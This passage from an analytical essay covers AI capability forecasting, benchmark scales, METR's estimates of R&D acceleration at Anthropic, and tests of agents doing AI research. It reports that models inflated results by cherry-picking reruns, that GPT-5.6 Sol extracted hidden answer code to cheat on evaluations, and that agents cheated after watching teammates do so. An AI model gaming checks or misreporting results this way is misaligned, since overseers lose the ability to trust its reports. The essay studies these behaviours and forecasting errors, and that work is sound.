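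Chan and colleagues took their optimistic ratio of about 1.4 from the same researchers. The contrast suggests that whether a software intelligence explosion is possible depends at least as much on how research uses compute as on λ. The two-thirds share is an assumption, and it would be too high if AI researchers found ways to test ideas with much less compute.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Critics replied that Anthropic had withheld much of the data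 and that its spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

Even if METR is right, this doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself, because Anthropic's hardware was still growing. A company could learn more by giving some research groups ten times as many agents, others ten times as much compute for experiments, and others both, then comparing how much each group improved a model over the same few months. If the extra agents helped only the groups that also had extra compute, more AI researchers alone probably couldn't drive an explosion.

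## What capability forecasts measure and how they have fared

METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as before depends on a scale for measuring improvement, and so do forecasts of AI. Most forecasts predict a benchmark score, the length of task a model can finish, or the date of a milestone. Each of these can mislead people about how able a model is or how much its ability is worth.

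### Why scores flatten near 100%

Test scores can't rise above 100%, so they level off near that limit even if ability keeps rising steadily. Suppose each additional 10 points of ability triples a model's odds of answering a typical question correctly. The table shows the model's scores on two tests, one 40 points harder than the other.

| Ability | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 1.2% |
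| 150 | 75% | 3.6% |
| 160 | 90% | 10% |
| 170 | 96.4% | 25% |
| 180 | 98.8% | 50% |

Ability rises by the same amount in every row. Someone who watched only the easier test would see gains of 25, 15, 6.4 and 2.4 points, and might think progress was nearly over. Someone who watched only the harder test would see the same gains in reverse order and might think progress was exploding. Both tests follow the same S-shaped curve:

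score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

Here A is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and s is how sharply the score responds to ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this curve to combine many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, started with nearly 40 benchmarks. It fits each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope to all the scores at once. Models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap. The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

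The index still needs new, harder tests, because if a model solves nearly everything, the scores give a lower limit for its ability but hardly any upper limit. METR had this problem with its *time horizon*, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set.

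### A steady index and a faster company

The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI puts the earlier trend, for non-reasoning models, at 6 points a year, so the rate has already changed once, although it has been steady for the past two years.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which the dashboard Globaia also shows. Epoch's trend line, fitted to records up to June, gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. The model was about five months ahead of the trend, but one result at the edge of the range is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

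METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts growth on Anthropic's own version of the index since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Epoch's figures are consistent with both this acceleration and the steady overall trend. Anthropic's best public model gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and about 24 a year from then until November 2026. Over the second period, the company went from five points below Epoch's trend line to six above it. Much of its acceleration was therefore catching up, which doesn't raise the record score until the company takes the lead.

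METR's figure also depends on how it does the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4.

The index doesn't separate ability from inference compute either. Five of the 13 record-holders on Epoch's current trend line are "Pro" versions of OpenAI models, which use more computing power on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored three points above GPT-5.5, as much as the trend adds in two and a half months. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that companies will keep increasing some mixture of ability and inference compute.

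### What the index leaves out

A steady rise in scores shows that models haven't reached a ceiling on the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks, but not how useful each extra point is. If 10 points triple the odds of success, a year's gain of 14 points raises a success rate of 90% to about 98%, and a rate of 1% to about 4.5%. For a company that uses AI to process invoices without checking them, the rise from 90% removes three-quarters of the errors and may decide whether the system is usable. For a mathematician with a proof checker, the rise from 1% cuts the average number of attempts needed to find a proof by more than three-quarters. That same rise is of almost no use to someone who needs the task done reliably.

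Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but that this makes it more puzzling that growth and employment have changed so little. Firms may need several years to reorganise around a new technology, or the benchmarks may leave out what makes most jobs difficult, and the index would be the same in either case.

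Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic, which developed both models, says they differ less in actual use than such scores suggest, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026).

### Peak ability and reliability

An average score also combines what a model can do at its best with how often it fails at easy tasks. Asking each question only once can't distinguish a model that always fails the same few easy questions from one that occasionally fails any of them, since both could average 97%.

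When a model has to be consistent, it matters whether it fails the same questions every time or makes random slips. If it always fails the same 3% of questions, it will still score 97% when it has to get each question right five times in a row. If it makes purely random slips 3% of the time, its score will fall to 86%.

METR's time horizons show a large gap between the tasks a model can sometimes finish and those it finishes reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 could finish tasks of 4 hours and 49 minutes half the time, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its horizon was only 27 minutes at an 80% success rate.

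These quantities need separate forecasts because different jobs depend on them. Finding a proof of an old conjecture takes only one success, and a verifier can discard thousands of failures, whereas running a company's payroll unsupervised for 250 working days requires getting every day right. A system that gets each day right 99% of the time has only an 8% chance of finishing the year without a mistake. To have a 90% chance, it would need to get each day right about 99.96% of the time. An AI solving a famous problem in 2026 would therefore be very little evidence about when AI could run the payroll.

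### Agents that try to do AI research

AI research is the kind of task that takeoff depends on most, and three groups tested agents on it directly in 2026.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch asked two models to invent a new method for the later stages of training. Epoch compared the results with a human-invented method in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

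Both models also inflated their results. They reran almost identical training runs and kept the best, which makes a useless method look good because the best of ten runs usually beats a single run. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models whose training data probably included the paper still fell short of the paper's result, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

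The test's standard of comparison is harsh, though, because Epoch chose a paper that had already succeeded, and many research projects fail. A good human researcher starting from scratch with the same budget might also have achieved much less than that paper did. The result is strong evidence that these agents couldn't reliably produce a good new method, but it doesn't mean they were worth 15% of a researcher.

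In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. They asked the papers' original authors to grade the results instead of relying on a fixed score. The grades were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help. Their weaknesses, as MINT Research summarises them, included misjudging what was worth publishing, failing to back out of bad approaches and responding unimaginatively when a study's design turned out to be flawed.

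The team had recorded its expectations beforehand. Nine of the 11 co-authors expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors they couldn't fix, but this never happened. The median co-author gave a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Two papers are a very small sample, and graders who have spent months on a question may be hard on anyone who approaches it differently, though they are also unusually well placed to notice a mistake.

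METR's test is closer to ordinary engineering. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, so results can be verified by timing the training. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 of work for each 1% gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, enough for a gain of about 4% at that rate. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two achieved about 1% and 1.5%. METR defines the *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which people and AI get equal value for money, and its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. Below the horizon, AI gave better value, but its returns diminished faster than people's as the budget grew.

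### Faster research with people in charge

Anthropic's progress sped up even though agents did badly at whole research projects. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate in a later system card was about 1.7, which METR raised to 1.9 by including models that Anthropic hadn't released. Staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant.

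The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff also said Anthropic's strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, since people answered quickly in informal polls. Even if they were right, the company as a whole could be only twice as fast. If AI makes 55% of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, for example because researchers still have to wait for training runs, the project takes about half as long.

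A forecast that AI will speed up research and a forecast that AI will do research alone can come true at very different times. AI has probably sped up research at one company, but the direct tests suggest that by the summer it was not yet doing research alone. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's caveat that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

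### How past forecasts did

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said something would take six months, a good guess was six to 18 months.

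| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
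| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath but still underestimated the score by 62 points. Part of the mistake came from assuming that scores rise in a straight line. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so ability can rise rapidly while scores are still low. Todd was also unsure in early 2025 whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, and often chose a number halfway between it and the earlier, slower trend.

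"Almost everyone" is somewhat too strong. In a survey at the start of 2025, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of that year was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. The forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and fairly close on most of the other tests. If both surveys counted FrontierMath scores the same way, these forecasters expected more progress by the end of 2025 than Todd later expected by the end of 2026.

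The five misses in the table are closer to one large mistake than to five separate ones, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have been too low on all five questions. The next forecasts could be too high instead. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

Many people were also overconfident. Carlini asked readers questions about AI in 2027 and had them give ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answers. On one question about a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no result could fall within more than half of them.

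### Where forecasters disagree now

Forecasters still disagree about how soon AI will do AI research with little human help. In a post quoted by thezvi, Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Arvind Narayanan, one of Kirgis's co-authors, is more sceptical, MINT Research reports. He doubts that AI can start improving itself just by raising measurable scores, but is open to the possibility that the limits on judgement and creativity could shift quickly.

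Recent results have favoured the earlier dates. thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But a twofold speedup with people in charge is still weak evidence about when agents will be able to work without them.

Some of the difference comes from the choice of milestone. An AI that makes useful research progress by itself might still leave many tasks to people, so it could arrive well before AI automates nearly all of a company's research.

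The rest seems to be a real disagreement about how far success on measurable tasks carries over to other work. AI research partly consists of such tasks, since a computer can measure how well a trained model performs. But each measurement may take days and thousands of chips, and no program can score how good a research question is. A few more rounds of tests like Kirgis and colleagues' should help settle this, because agents close to automating research would soon get papers accepted.

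### The errors that three assumptions produce

Much of the disagreement also depends on what forecasters assume about returns to intelligence and about teams.

Suppose a forecaster assumes that ability has saturated at 174 on Epoch's index, but it keeps rising by 14 points a year. After two years the forecast is 28 points too low. If every 10 points triple the odds of success, a model's success rate on a task will have risen from 5% to about 53%, while the forecaster still expects 5%. Assuming that returns never saturate leads to the opposite error in fields such as election forecasting, where better models may have almost no reducible error left.

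Forecasts of large projects are too optimistic if they assume that a team's output grows in proportion to its size. On that assumption, a hundred agents finish 100 agent-days of work in one day. If their output instead grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.54, as data from the smallest programming teams suggested, they do the work of 12 agents and take about eight days. If Amdahl's law limits their speedup to threefold, they take more than a month. With an exponent of 0.54, the assumption overstates output by a factor of about 3 for ten agents and about 70 for 10,000. All of these estimates of completion time are too short if no agent on the team is capable of the task.

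Testing only single agents can make an evaluator miss an ability. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent try. An evaluator who runs it 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing no successes and may report that the model can't do it. A company that runs 100 agents with a verifier has an 87% chance of at least one success. Single-agent tests can also miss dangerous behaviour, since most of Vaid's agents cheated only after they saw a teammate get away with it. Such tests can also make a team look better than it is, because an agent that has all the facts may do well on a problem that a team fails when its members don't share what they know.

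These errors can partly cancel out. A forecaster who sees one agent fail a test and assumes that a thousand would succeed could be right by luck, and would learn little from it.

### What a forecast should state

A forecast such as "AI will do the work of a good researcher by 2028" states none of these assumptions. It would be easier to score, and more useful to someone who disagreed, if it stated the model, the number of agents, the elapsed time, the total cost and whether a verifier exists. The table gives an example of such a forecast, based on Kirgis and colleagues' test.

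| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | The highest-scoring public model on Epoch's index on 31 December 2027, with settings that any customer can use |
| Number of agents | Up to 100 copies |
| Elapsed time | Six days per paper |
| Total cost | Up to $10,000 per paper, including experiments and failed attempts |
| Verifier | None, so the original authors grade each paper |

The forecaster would then give a probability that, for example, at least three papers out of ten earn a weak acceptance or better. A threshold of three tests peak ability and a threshold of nine tests reliability, so it makes sense to forecast both.

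A forecast should specify the settings a model runs with, because they can change a result as much as a new model does. Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. The forecast should also include the cost of failed attempts, because companies usually announce the run that worked. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR that most of their time went into ideas that failed, and METR counted that time in the cost of the human work.

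If a verifier exists, the forecaster also has to specify how to count results when an agent fools it. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer to one of its software tasks. The model cheated so often on these tasks that its time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports a time horizon of about 11 hours if the cheats count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. A forecast of 100 hours would be far too high or far too low, depending on which rule was used.

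Stating the conditions also makes a wrong forecast more informative. If the papers fail at $10,000 each but succeed at $100,000, the forecaster judged the agents' abilities correctly but underestimated the price, which may fall within a year or two. If a single agent does as well as the hundred, the forecaster was wrong about the value of a team. If neither succeeds at any price the company is willing to pay, the model itself is probably the problem, and more copies of it are unlikely to help.
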